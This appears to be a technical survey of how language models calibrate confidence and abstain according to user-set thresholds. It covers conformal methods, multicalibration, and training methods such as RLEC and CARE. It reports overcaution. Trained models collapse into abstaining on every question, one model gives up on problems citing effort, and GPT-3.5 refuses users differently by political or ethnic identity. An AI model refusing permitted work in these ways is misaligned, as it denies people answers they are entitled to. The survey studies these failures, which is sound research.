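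NQ-Open was much harder for the model, which probably explains part of the problem. With the threshold stated in its prompt and no filter, 57% of the model's TriviaQA answers were right, but only 26% of its NQ-Open answers were. The odds of a right answer were therefore about 1.33 and 0.35, which differ by a factor of 3.8. If a given score is equally strong evidence in both sets, the odds that a draft with that score is right should be lower on NQ-Open by the same factor. A score that means a 0.85 probability of being right on TriviaQA (odds of 5.7) would then mean about 0.60 on NQ-Open (odds of 1.5).

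Correcting for this changes only β, so a developer could estimate a new domain's overall accuracy from a modest graded sample and shift every probability accordingly. The correction would be imperfect here, because the selector also ranked NQ-Open drafts less well (79% of right drafts outscored wrong ones). Terven and colleagues deliberately didn't refit on NQ-Open, so their result shows what happens without labels from the new domain. Refitting would probably have avoided most of the loss, if only because the system would have abstained on almost every question.

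The grading also understated the selector's performance on NQ-Open, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. A check of 150 responses across both sets found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these raised the selector's utility on NQ-Open to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero. One person did the checking, starting from labels that ChatGPT had proposed, and most responses remain unchecked, so it is uncertain whether the selector did worse than always abstaining.

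A confidence score that is accurate in one domain can be misleading in another. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. If a user's threshold is 0.75, the system should release the SQuAD answers and withhold the others, but it can't distinguish them by a score of 0.6. Recalibrating once on equal numbers of both would replace 0.6 with about 0.63, so the system would withhold both. Recalibrating separately would give 0.80 for SQuAD and 0.45 for the others, so the system would release only the SQuAD answers.

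Kamath and colleagues also studied what to do without graded examples from the new domain. They trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 48.2% of the mixture using the raw probabilities, 53.7% using a calibrator trained only on SQuAD, and 56.1% using one also trained on a third dataset, different from the test questions. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed it to answer 74.9%. Examples from a third dataset helped most when that dataset resembled the test questions, as when both used snippets from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A developer with no graded questions about veterinary doses might therefore do better to use some from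 human medicine than from film trivia.

### Conformal guarantees

Recalibration produces an estimate, which may be wrong if the graded sample happens to be unrepresentative. Conformal methods also use graded examples, but they provide a guarantee that holds even when the underlying score is poor.

In its basic form, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers. The guarantee is

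P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is an error level that the developer picks. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the developer has 99 graded questions. For each question, the developer measures how badly the right answer fits the model's predictions, sorts the 99 values, and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose value is at or below the cut-off. The new question's right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the set. A poor score makes the sets larger without breaking the guarantee. A system can then abstain when the set contains more than one answer.

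The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely. If parents start asking harder questions than those in the graded sample, or the developer updates the model, the guarantee no longer applies.

Methods also differ in which error rate they control. Some limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. By this measure, a system that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong has an error rate of 6%, and so does a system that answers only 10 and gets 6 wrong. Terven and colleagues, discussing conformal abstention, distinguish this rate from selective risk, which is the share of answered questions that the system gets wrong. Selective risk is 10% for the first system and 60% for the second, and it is more relevant to a user's threshold.

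Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a method that limits selective risk, the error rate among the questions a system answers. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among the graded questions the system would have answered. It then computes an upper bound, the highest true error rate compatible with that count at a chosen confidence level. The developer uses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target.

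### Why an average can fail a group

A guarantee about selective risk across all questions still allows much higher error rates for some groups of questions than for others. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are about general subjects and 3% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are about medicine and 23% of those are wrong. Overall risk is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, so the system meets a 5% target even though nearly a quarter of its medical answers are wrong. If medicine grows to 30% of the answers, overall risk rises to 9% and the system misses the target.

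Experiments have shown both failures. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* calibrated a standard method jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks. The method met its target on average but not in each category, while an adaptive version came close to the target in both. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions between calibration and testing, a single threshold exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials.

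*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that a guarantee for each individual question is infeasible without assumptions about how the data are distributed, so it aims for a guarantee within each group, such as a domain, a topic or a population of users. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the input, and reports better reliability in subgroups.

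Salem and colleagues set a threshold for every group in a hierarchy, for example all questions, then medicine, then hard medical questions. Each group has to pass a stricter test so that all the guarantees can hold at once. They tested this on 1,172 school science questions, sorted into easy, medium and hard by the model's own confidence. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of the questions and got 7.0% of those wrong. With the hierarchy, it answered 47.8% and got 1.8% of those wrong, and none of the 500 trials exceeded the 10% error limit. The share Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 69.5% to 47.5%. An error rate near 2%, well below the limit, suggests that the method withheld many answers it could safely have given. On a harder benchmark, the models either declined every question or, in Llama's case, still exceeded the limit in the worst group.

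Even the simpler method didn't fully meet its guarantee. With the mix of questions unchanged, Qwen3-4B exceeded 10% in 11% of trials instead of at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a loose bound from a small calibration sample, but a loose bound should make a system more cautious. Random variation in the test questions could explain some of the excess, and so could the selection step, because choosing the loosest of 100 candidate thresholds gives an unsafe one many chances to pass by luck.

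The preprint *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes CAP, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For each input, CAP chooses a conformal risk level and returns one answer, a set of answers or an abstention. Compared with methods that use a fixed risk level, it improved hallucination detection by up to 22.2%, as measured by how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Accuracy rose by up to 3.2%, accuracy averaged over increasing amounts of abstention rose by 21.2%, and calibration error fell by more than 70%.

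CAP met its target of 90% coverage, but coverage in conformal work is how often the set contains the right answer, and a set that lists every option always contains it. The guarantee also applies to the policy's average performance, so the policy could still be too bold with one group and too cautious with another. A developer could in principle reward the policy differently for each user, which would make it similar to an abstention profile.

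### Multicalibration

Multicalibration corrects a model's probabilities within many groups of questions at once. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. The two errors can cancel, leaving the model perfectly calibrated on average. For questions with the same confidence score in any listed group, multicalibration requires the share of right answers to match that score. Groups can overlap, so a question can belong to both "medicine" and "ambiguous".

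The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of examples. It shifts the confidence scores there to match the observed accuracy, and repeats until no large gap remains. In small groups it can fit noise, so Detommaso and colleagues correct over wider ranges of scores and stop when a separate set of examples shows no further improvement.

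The result was tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. A language model had grouped the prompts by answering yes-or-no questions about each one. The table gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in six of the 16 topics, calculated as the square root of the average squared error across models.

| Topic | Before | Logistic recalibration without groups | Multicalibration |
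|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 25 points | 8 | 8 |
| Law | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Ethics | 42 | 15 | 14 |
| Security | 39 | 19 | 15 |
| Religion | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Miscellaneous | 16 | 18 | 17 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration, and the groups added little except in a few topics such as security. Groups that matched the topics directly might have helped more.

The formal guarantee is also weakest for small groups, where a profile relies on it most, because a group's permitted squared error is inversely proportional to its share of the data. With an overall tolerance of 0.001, a group with 1% of the questions may have a squared error of 0.1, or a typical gap of 32 percentage points. Detommaso and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration data, and excludes prompts written to fool the system.

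Domains may not be the most useful groups for calibration. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at computer-security answers from Qwen3-8B that a predictor calibrated by topic had rated 70% to 80% likely to be right. The predictor was accurate on average, since 74.7% of these answers were right. But only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. A user with a threshold of 0.7 would have received all of these answers, while a threshold of 0.85 would have withheld them all, including the more reliable group.

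Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the squared error of the predictions by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with calibrating by topic alone. Using only the reasoning groups, without topic labels, also improved calibration within topics. If this holds for other models, a developer who can read the model's reasoning may need to calibrate fewer domains separately.

### How many graded examples it takes

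Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that selective risk in a domain is below 5%. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of seeing n answers without an error would be 0.95^n. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 answered examples without an error are enough. If the developer allows for some errors, the test needs more examples but becomes easier for a good system to pass:

| Errors allowed | Answered examples needed | Chance that a system with a true risk of 2% passes |
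|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

A profile with 10 domains and 20 user groups has 200 combinations. At 59 examples each, they require 11,800 examples. If a pharmacist or another specialist took five minutes to grade each one, the grading would take nearly 1,000 hours, and the developer would have to repeat it for every new model. Withheld drafts don't count towards the total, so at 60% coverage the system would need about 19,700 questions.

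Testing 59 examples per combination also wouldn't support a claim about all 200 combinations at once. If every combination had a true risk of exactly 5%, about ten would still pass by luck. To have 95% confidence in all 200 at once, the developer could divide the 5% chance of a mistake by 200, which raises the requirement to 162 examples per combination, or 32,400 in total.

The developer can reduce these numbers by pooling examples from combinations assumed to be similar. The strongest assumption is that, for a given question, accuracy doesn't depend on the user. The developer then needs only 590 examples for a given threshold, 59 from each domain. The assumption is reasonable for a nurse and a parent who provide the same details, but less so for people who write in different languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model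 built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

A weaker assumption lets each example count twice, once for its domain and once for its user group. If 1,180 examples are spread evenly across 20 user groups and 10 domains, each group has 59 examples and each domain has 118. But each combination of group and domain has only about six, so serious problems in one combination can go unnoticed. If half the medical answers to one user group are wrong and the other 19 groups have a risk of 2.5%, the overall risk for medicine is only about 4.9%.

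The probabilities can share information in a similar way. Fitting α and β separately for each combination means estimating 400 numbers. The developer could instead fit

p = σ(αz + β + d + u),

where d is an adjustment for the domain and u an adjustment for the user group. This takes 30 numbers, since one domain and one group can serve as the reference with no adjustment. Detommaso and colleagues tested a similar regression with a term for each group, and its squared error on MMLU was about the same as that of full multicalibration. The formula assumes that the adjustments add up. It would miss a model that handles medicine well in English and trivia well in Spanish but does unusually badly on medicine in Spanish.

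In Salem and colleagues' hierarchy, a group with too few examples to pass its own test uses the threshold of the broader group above it. This keeps the system useful in rare domains, but it assumes that rare questions are no riskier than the rest. Questions about children's doses, for example, may be riskier. A developer could instead collect graded examples for such a group and have the system refer its questions to a person until there are enough.

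## Training a model to follow different thresholds

A model that applied the threshold itself, instead of leaving this to an external program, could ask for the child's weight or abstain without first drafting a full answer. Telling a model the threshold may not be enough to make it comply. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation that they would lose up to 100 points for each error on a set of school maths problems, but the models almost never abstained. A developer who wants a model to respond to a threshold may therefore have to train it to do so.

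### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues propose Reinforced Hesitation, a reinforcement learning method. The model attempts questions with known answers, and training makes replies that earn higher rewards more likely. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. λ is the same error penalty as L, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

Five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, were trained on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, each with a different penalty. Every copy then attempted 2,538 other problems 16 times each.

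| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lost less than one right answer per 100 attempts. But raising it from 5 to 10 lost 19 right answers per 100 attempts and avoided only 2.5 wrong ones, or about 7.6 right answers lost for each error avoided. That trade is worthwhile for a user whose penalty is 10 but not for one whose penalty is 5. Training at neighbouring penalties sometimes made little difference. For a user whose penalty is 2, the copy trained at λ = 1 did slightly better than the copy trained at λ = 2.

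The pattern was stronger on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. A smaller model trained without a penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

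Some of this caution was misplaced. The λ = 10 model abstained on 71.9% of its attempts at one puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved every time. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions and found that 59% mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Each reply had a word limit, so the model may have learned to abstain when it was nearing that limit as well as when it doubted the answer.

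They also compared the five MATH copies with a single model that states its confidence, combined with an external threshold. At a penalty of 10, the specialised copy scored 18.6 points more per 100 questions. Part of this lead comes from the bunching of the stated confidences. External thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 gave almost identical results, with 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong, while a threshold of 0.91 cut right answers to 42.7% and wrong ones to 2.6%. Keeping the threshold at 0.83 for a penalty of 10 would have scored 80.9 − 58 = 22.9, compared with 42.7 − 26 = 16.7 at 0.91. This change alone would have cut the lead to about 12 points, and recalibrating the confidences might have cut it further.

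Mohamadi and colleagues chained the copies, passing each problem from the most cautious copy to less cautious ones until one answered. This adds little for a user with a fixed penalty. Stopping the chain after the λ = 5 copy gave 82.6% right and 5.4% wrong, practically the same as using that copy alone, but took about a third more calls.

### One model told the threshold

With separate copies, a user who wants a threshold of 0.87 needs someone to train another copy. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random from the same five values and stated in the prompt. This model abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate copies. It also did slightly worse than a model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five. It seems to have learned mostly one compromise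 policy for all the penalties.

An attempt in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) failed more completely. For each training question, Wu and colleagues drew a threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for an error to t/(1 − t). On competition maths, the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was. It abstained too often even at t = 0, where errors carry no penalty, and often got fewer answers right than a model trained in the usual way. Wu and colleagues concluded that mixing thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

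### How the threshold disappeared

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. Wu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples several replies to the same question. GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely.

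Suppose a group of eight replies contains four right answers and four wrong ones, and the stated threshold is p. At p = 0.5, a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the average is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and the advantages are +1 and −1. At p = 0.9, a right answer still earns +1 but a wrong one earns −9, so the average is −4 and the rewards lie 5 above and 5 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation of 5 gives +1 and −1 again, so the advantages are the same even though the penalty is nine times larger. If the algorithm only subtracts the average, the advantages are ±1 at p = 0.5 and ±5 at p = 0.9.

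Suppose a model is equally unsure about 100 questions. Its answers are always right on 70 of them and always wrong on the other 30, and it abstains in four of the eight responses in every group. With p = 0.9, it should learn to abstain on all 100, because an answer has only a 70% chance of being right.

With the division, abstaining has an advantage of −1 on the 70 questions and +1 on the 30. These add up to −40 at every p above 0, so the model learns to answer. Without the division, the advantages at p = 0.9 are −0.5 and +4.5, which add up to +100, so the model learns to abstain. At p = 0.5 the total is −20 and it learns to answer, as it should. In this simplified case, the division makes the model behave as though every user had asked for a threshold of 0.5.

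A group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions does preserve some of the difference. With three right, three wrong and two abstentions, the normalised advantage of abstaining is −0.64 at p = 0.1 and +0.64 at p = 0.9. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 roughly doubled the computation needed to generate replies and still didn't make the model follow the threshold.

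The division can't be the whole explanation, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that leaves it out, and their conditioned model still responded only weakly. Their run may have been too short, since they report results only up to step 150. The successful model described next trained for nearly 600 steps, and its behaviour at the strictest threshold began to differ from its behaviour at the other thresholds only around the middle of training.

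### Keeping the signal without losing stability

The RLEC method of He and colleagues subtracts the group average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, questions with strict thresholds can dominate training and cause abrupt changes in the model, because the penalty p/(1 − p) rises from 9 at p = 0.9 to 99 at p = 0.99. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b, where a larger b shrinks the rewards more at strict thresholds.

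| b | Right / wrong at p = 0.1 | Right / wrong at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / −0.11 | 1 / −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.32 / −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.90 / −0.10 | 0.10 / −0.90 |

An abstention earns 0 in every case. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected reward is

(1 − p)^(b−1) × (q − p),

which is positive exactly when q is above p. The choice of b therefore leaves the best policy unchanged and affects only the strength of the signal. For the 100 doubtful questions at p = 0.9, raising b from 0 to 1 shrinks the total in favour of abstaining from 100 to 10.

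When He and colleagues kept b at 0, the model learned to distinguish thresholds early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it barely distinguished them. RLEC starts at 0 and raises b steadily to 1, so that the model learns the differences while the signal is strong and its abstention rate stabilizes afterwards.

The case for this schedule is weaker than the case for removing the division. Keeping b at 0.5 gave a slightly higher final score and smaller misses, although the model separated the thresholds only late in training. He and colleagues preferred the schedule partly because the model got more answers right when it had to answer everything, but the average difference was less than one percentage point. They trained each version only once, so chance could explain a difference that small.

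### What RLEC achieved

The main RLEC model was trained from Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 maths and general-knowledge questions, with targets between 0 and 0.9. In tests on eight benchmarks, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The earlier method, as reproduced by He and colleagues, hardly changed over the same range.

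An accuracy of 81% misses the 90% target by nine points, but the miss is more serious than that because a model that followed the threshold would usually score above 90%, with its surest answers raising the average. Reaching 90% doesn't prove that a model followed the threshold, since it could have mixed near-certain answers with guesses.

The results also differ greatly between benchmarks. The table shows the average shortfall in accuracy across ten targets from 0 to 0.9, where a target the model met counts as zero. The score is the same measure as the utility in Terven and colleagues' experiment, so a model that never answers scores 0.

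| Benchmark | Accuracy when it must answer | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.2% | 0.0 points | +0.477 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 70.5% | 0.0 | +0.333 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 67.6% | 1.0 | +0.264 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67.4% | 1.5 | +0.262 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 19.8% | 9.0 | +0.056 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.2% | 15.7 | −0.016 |
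| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 14.2% | 25.9 | −0.048 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 4.8% | 38.1 | −0.107 |

The clearest success was on MATH-500, where the model got only 70.5% right when it had to answer everything but met essentially every accuracy target, including 90%, when it could abstain. The nine-point average shortfall on AIME probably reflects how He and colleagues score abstention rather than overconfidence. They count accuracy as zero if the model gives no answers at all, so declining every problem at p = 0.9 would miss that target by 90 points, which averages to exactly 9 across the ten targets. It seems that the model did this and met every other target.

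The method hardly worked on obscure facts. The average shortfall on SimpleQA Verified was 38.1 points, compared with 38.9 for a model trained without a penalty. RLEC halved the loss in score there, from −0.213 to −0.107, but mainly by answering less often, since the answers it still gave were about as unreliable as before. A larger model with 30 billion parameters came within about 0.1 points of its targets when He and colleagues pooled all the questions, but fell short by 20.9 points on AA-Omniscience and 36.8 on SimpleQA Verified. A profile for drug doses relies on this kind of factual recall, so the success on maths may be weak evidence that such a profile would work.

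He and colleagues say that RLEC is, to their knowledge, the first method to successfully train a single language model to follow explicit confidence targets. Whether it is the first depends on how narrowly the task is defined, since Arora and colleagues also trained one model to follow five stated levels of caution. There is good evidence from competition maths that RLEC gives finer control. As the target rose in steps of 0.01, abstention rose steadily, apart from small fluctuations, and it kept rising between 0.90 and 0.95, above any target used in training.

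### Thresholds missing from the training data

RLEC's training used targets rounded to two decimals, so it covered nearly every value a user might choose up to 0.9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested training with only two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. Moon fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on example replies to 2,276 trivia questions instead of using reinforcement learning. In examples with a threshold, the reply gave an answer only if the model's recalibrated P(True) score exceeded that threshold. In examples with no rule or an instruction never to abstain, the reply always gave an answer.

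| Stated threshold | In the training data? | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 17% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.6 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0% |

The model answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, although 0.3 requires less certainty. The training examples probably contributed to this. At 0.9, the target was an answer for only 3.3% of the questions, so the model could learn to treat that threshold as little more than an instruction to abstain. Neither threshold used in training was below 0.5, so the model had no examples of what to do there.

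In a follow-up, Moon trained the model at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The new version answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, it beat a policy of never answering. However, it failed a test that Moon had fixed before the run, which required its decisions at each unseen threshold to match the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring trained one. Its decisions did not meet this requirement at any unseen threshold. The follow-up also used 50% more training examples and had only one run, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

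The result may be partly specific to OLMo 3. With Qwen2.5-7B, the target was an answer for 29% of the questions at the 0.9 threshold, and the version trained at two thresholds did better at the unseen threshold of 0.75 than it would have by never answering. A developer who tries this method should probably check that every trained threshold has a reasonable number of both answers and abstentions as targets.

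Applying an external threshold to the original OLMo 3 required no retraining and did better than the version trained at two thresholds when both were tested at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. The external threshold did need graded examples for calibration. At 0.75, calibrating on 100 trivia questions gave a worse result than never answering, while 200 questions were enough for a small gain.

### Training the stated confidence instead

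After their conditioned model failed, Wu and colleagues trained the model to state a confidence c with each answer and left the threshold to an external rule. This can teach the model about every threshold at once. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a threshold p, an answer is worth y − p, and the rule releases it whenever c is at least p. Adding up its value over all thresholds from 0 to c gives

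cy − c²/2.

If the answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is cq − c²/2, which is highest when c = q. A model that maximises this reward therefore outputs its true probability of being right.

Wu and colleagues report that, on difficult maths problems, being able to abstain raised the log ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 for a 4-billion-parameter model trained in this way and by 0.207 for GPT-5. Each increase is relative to the same model's results when it must answer everything, so the smaller model gained more from abstaining but did not necessarily make fewer errors than GPT-5.

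Models trained with this kind of reward tend to state only a few round confidence values. One such model, tested by He and colleagues, always gave its confidence to one decimal place, so thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 produced identical behaviour. This approach still scored slightly higher on average than RLEC with their 4-billion-parameter models, but RLEC scored higher with the larger ones. When larger models trained by the two methods answered the same share of questions, their error rates were about equal. RLEC's main advantage was that its models could become more cautious when the target required it.

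*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) presents a method called CARE, which addresses the coarse scores by comparing each answer's confidence with that of other answers. During training, CARE pools 384 answers to 12 maths questions and sorts them by confidence. For a given error tolerance, such as 5%, it finds the lowest cut-off that keeps the error rate among answers above it within that tolerance. It then rewards the model when a right answer's confidence is above the cut-off or a wrong answer's is below it, and the reward grows with the distance from the cut-off.

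CARE repeats this for several tolerances. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a confidence of 0.75. The answer earns a reward under a strict tolerance with a cut-off of 0.9, because the system would withhold it, but incurs a penalty under a looser tolerance with a cut-off of 0.6. Further rewards encourage the model to vary its confidence scores rather than repeat 0.8 and 0.9.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on maths with CARE rather than the earlier confidence reward raised the share of maths questions the system could answer with an error rate of at most 5% from 0.8% to 42.4%. When the model was trained on HotpotQA instead, the share on unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

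The first comparison somewhat overstates CARE's advantage, because the measure heavily penalises repeated scores. If a model gives its top confidence to 1,000 answers and 60 of them are wrong, no threshold can keep errors within 5%, and coverage drops to zero. Rewarding varied scores without CARE's cut-off reward already raised the share from 0.8% to 16.3%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also measure coverage at the cut-off that works best on the test answers, which a deployer can't know in advance. The gains were uneven on a smaller Gemma model. Coverage on maths rose only from 0.0% to 0.7%, and after training on HotpotQA, coverage on unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 7.8% to 5.0%.

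CARE's cut-off reward depends on the order of the scores and doesn't require a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right, so a developer would still need to recalibrate the scores before comparing them with a user's threshold.

### When training ends in bluffing or total abstention

Early in training, a model may not yet be able to tell which questions it can answer, so it can only change how often it abstains overall. If a share q of its answers is right and each wrong answer carries a penalty of λ, the average value of answering is q − λ(1 − q). The model gains by answering everything when this value is positive, even questions it can only guess at, and by abstaining on everything when it is negative. For a model that gets 84% right, about what the logic-puzzle model reached without a penalty, the value is +0.68 at λ = 1, −0.76 at λ = 10 and −2.36 at λ = 20. The model has to learn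 to tell easy questions from hard ones before training pushes it to always answer or always abstain.

The puzzle model also started from a worse position than 84%. Before training, it ran over the length limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones, and Mohamadi and colleagues deducted half the penalty for each unfinished reply. At λ = 20, an unfinished attempt lost 10 points, while "I don't know" lost none. This probably contributed to the collapse. For MATH, they first trained the model briefly to use the required format. None of the five copies collapsed, but none had a penalty above 10. Starting with a low penalty and raising it once the model can finish its answers might also help.

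It is hard to train a model out of always abstaining or always answering. If all eight replies in a group abstain, they all earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and training does not push the model back towards answering. If all eight are wrong, they all earn the same penalty, and the advantages are again 0. A model can therefore keep answering questions it always gets wrong, because no sampled reply abstains and earns a higher reward. The prompt has to elicit some abstentions before the penalty for wrong answers can reinforce them. Moon also cites a 2026 paper by Che and colleagues on reinforcement learning that leads a model to always abstain.

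Stated confidence can collapse in a similar way when a model is trained to report it. In one of Moon's experiments, two of three fine-tuned versions of OLMo 3 stated a confidence of 29% for about 99% of answers. An external threshold would then release or withhold almost all of their answers, depending on whether it was set below or above 29%.

A developer could instead try to control abstention through the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. If a pattern of activations is associated with abstaining, strengthening or weakening it could change how often the model abstains without retraining. If unanswerable questions, doubtful knowledge and harm had separate patterns, a profile could adjust one of these grounds for abstaining without changing the others. But the strength of an adjustment isn't a probability, so the developer would have to grade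 answers at several strengths to find the one that matches a threshold of 0.9. They would also have to check that making the model answer more often when its knowledge is doubtful doesn't weaken its refusal to help with a poisoning.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | Control | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each penalty | One training run per penalty, and several models to store and update | Strong differences between models, but no settings in between | Collapse into total abstention at high penalties |
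| One model told the threshold | One longer training run with many thresholds | Fine steps, at least on maths | Missed targets on obscure facts, and erratic behaviour if training covers few thresholds |
| An external threshold on a confidence score | Graded questions from each domain, and usually an extra step to score each answer | Any threshold, which a program enforces exactly | Too many errors or too few answers if the score is coarse or badly calibrated |

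All three need questions with checkable answers. Separate models make most sense when a company needs only two or three fixed levels of risk, such as one for a homework app and another for a clinical tool. They become impractical when each user can choose a threshold for each domain.

A conditioned model alone would be a poor way to enforce the children's clinic's minimum of 0.90 on doses. RLEC's 4-billion-parameter model fell short of that level on average, and the clinic can't check a reply against its minimum if the reply has no confidence score. An external threshold is better, provided the clinic calibrates it on graded questions about children's doses. A conditioned model could still write the draft. If it is told that the parent wants 0.95, it can ask for the child's weight before attempting a dose, and the external program can check any dose it then gives.

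## Testing whether behaviour is consistent across users and wordings

An abstention profile is meant to treat people differently, which makes unfair treatment harder to spot. Suppose the children's clinic sets a threshold of 0.74 for logged-in nurses and 0.90 for parents. The clinic may have wanted the system to answer a nurse's question about a dose and decline the same question from a parent, but it never chose to have the system answer one parent and decline another who asked in less fluent English.

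A difference between users is intended if someone can trace it to a declared setting and it goes in the declared direction. At the clinic, only drafts with a probability between 0.74 and 0.90 should reach nurses but not parents. If a parent receives a dose that the system withholds from a nurse, the difference goes in the wrong direction. If the system withholds a draft with a probability of 0.97 from a parent, the parents' threshold of 0.90 can't be the reason.

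### Refusals that follow a stated identity

Much of the direct evidence of unintended differences comes from older models. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with a short biography of the user, followed by a request that the model only sometimes refuses. They sent more than 225,000 requests and had GPT-4o label the refusals.

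The model tended to refuse requests for political arguments that the user would probably dislike. It refused 44% of requests for conservative positions from conservative users and 76% from liberal users. For liberal positions, it refused 68% of requests from conservative users and 40% from liberal users. The more conservative a football team's supporters were in real life, the more the model's refusals of that team's fans resembled its refusals of conservative users (correlation 0.42). When users asked for prohibited information, the model refused women more often than men and Asian-Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It refused the oldest users least often.

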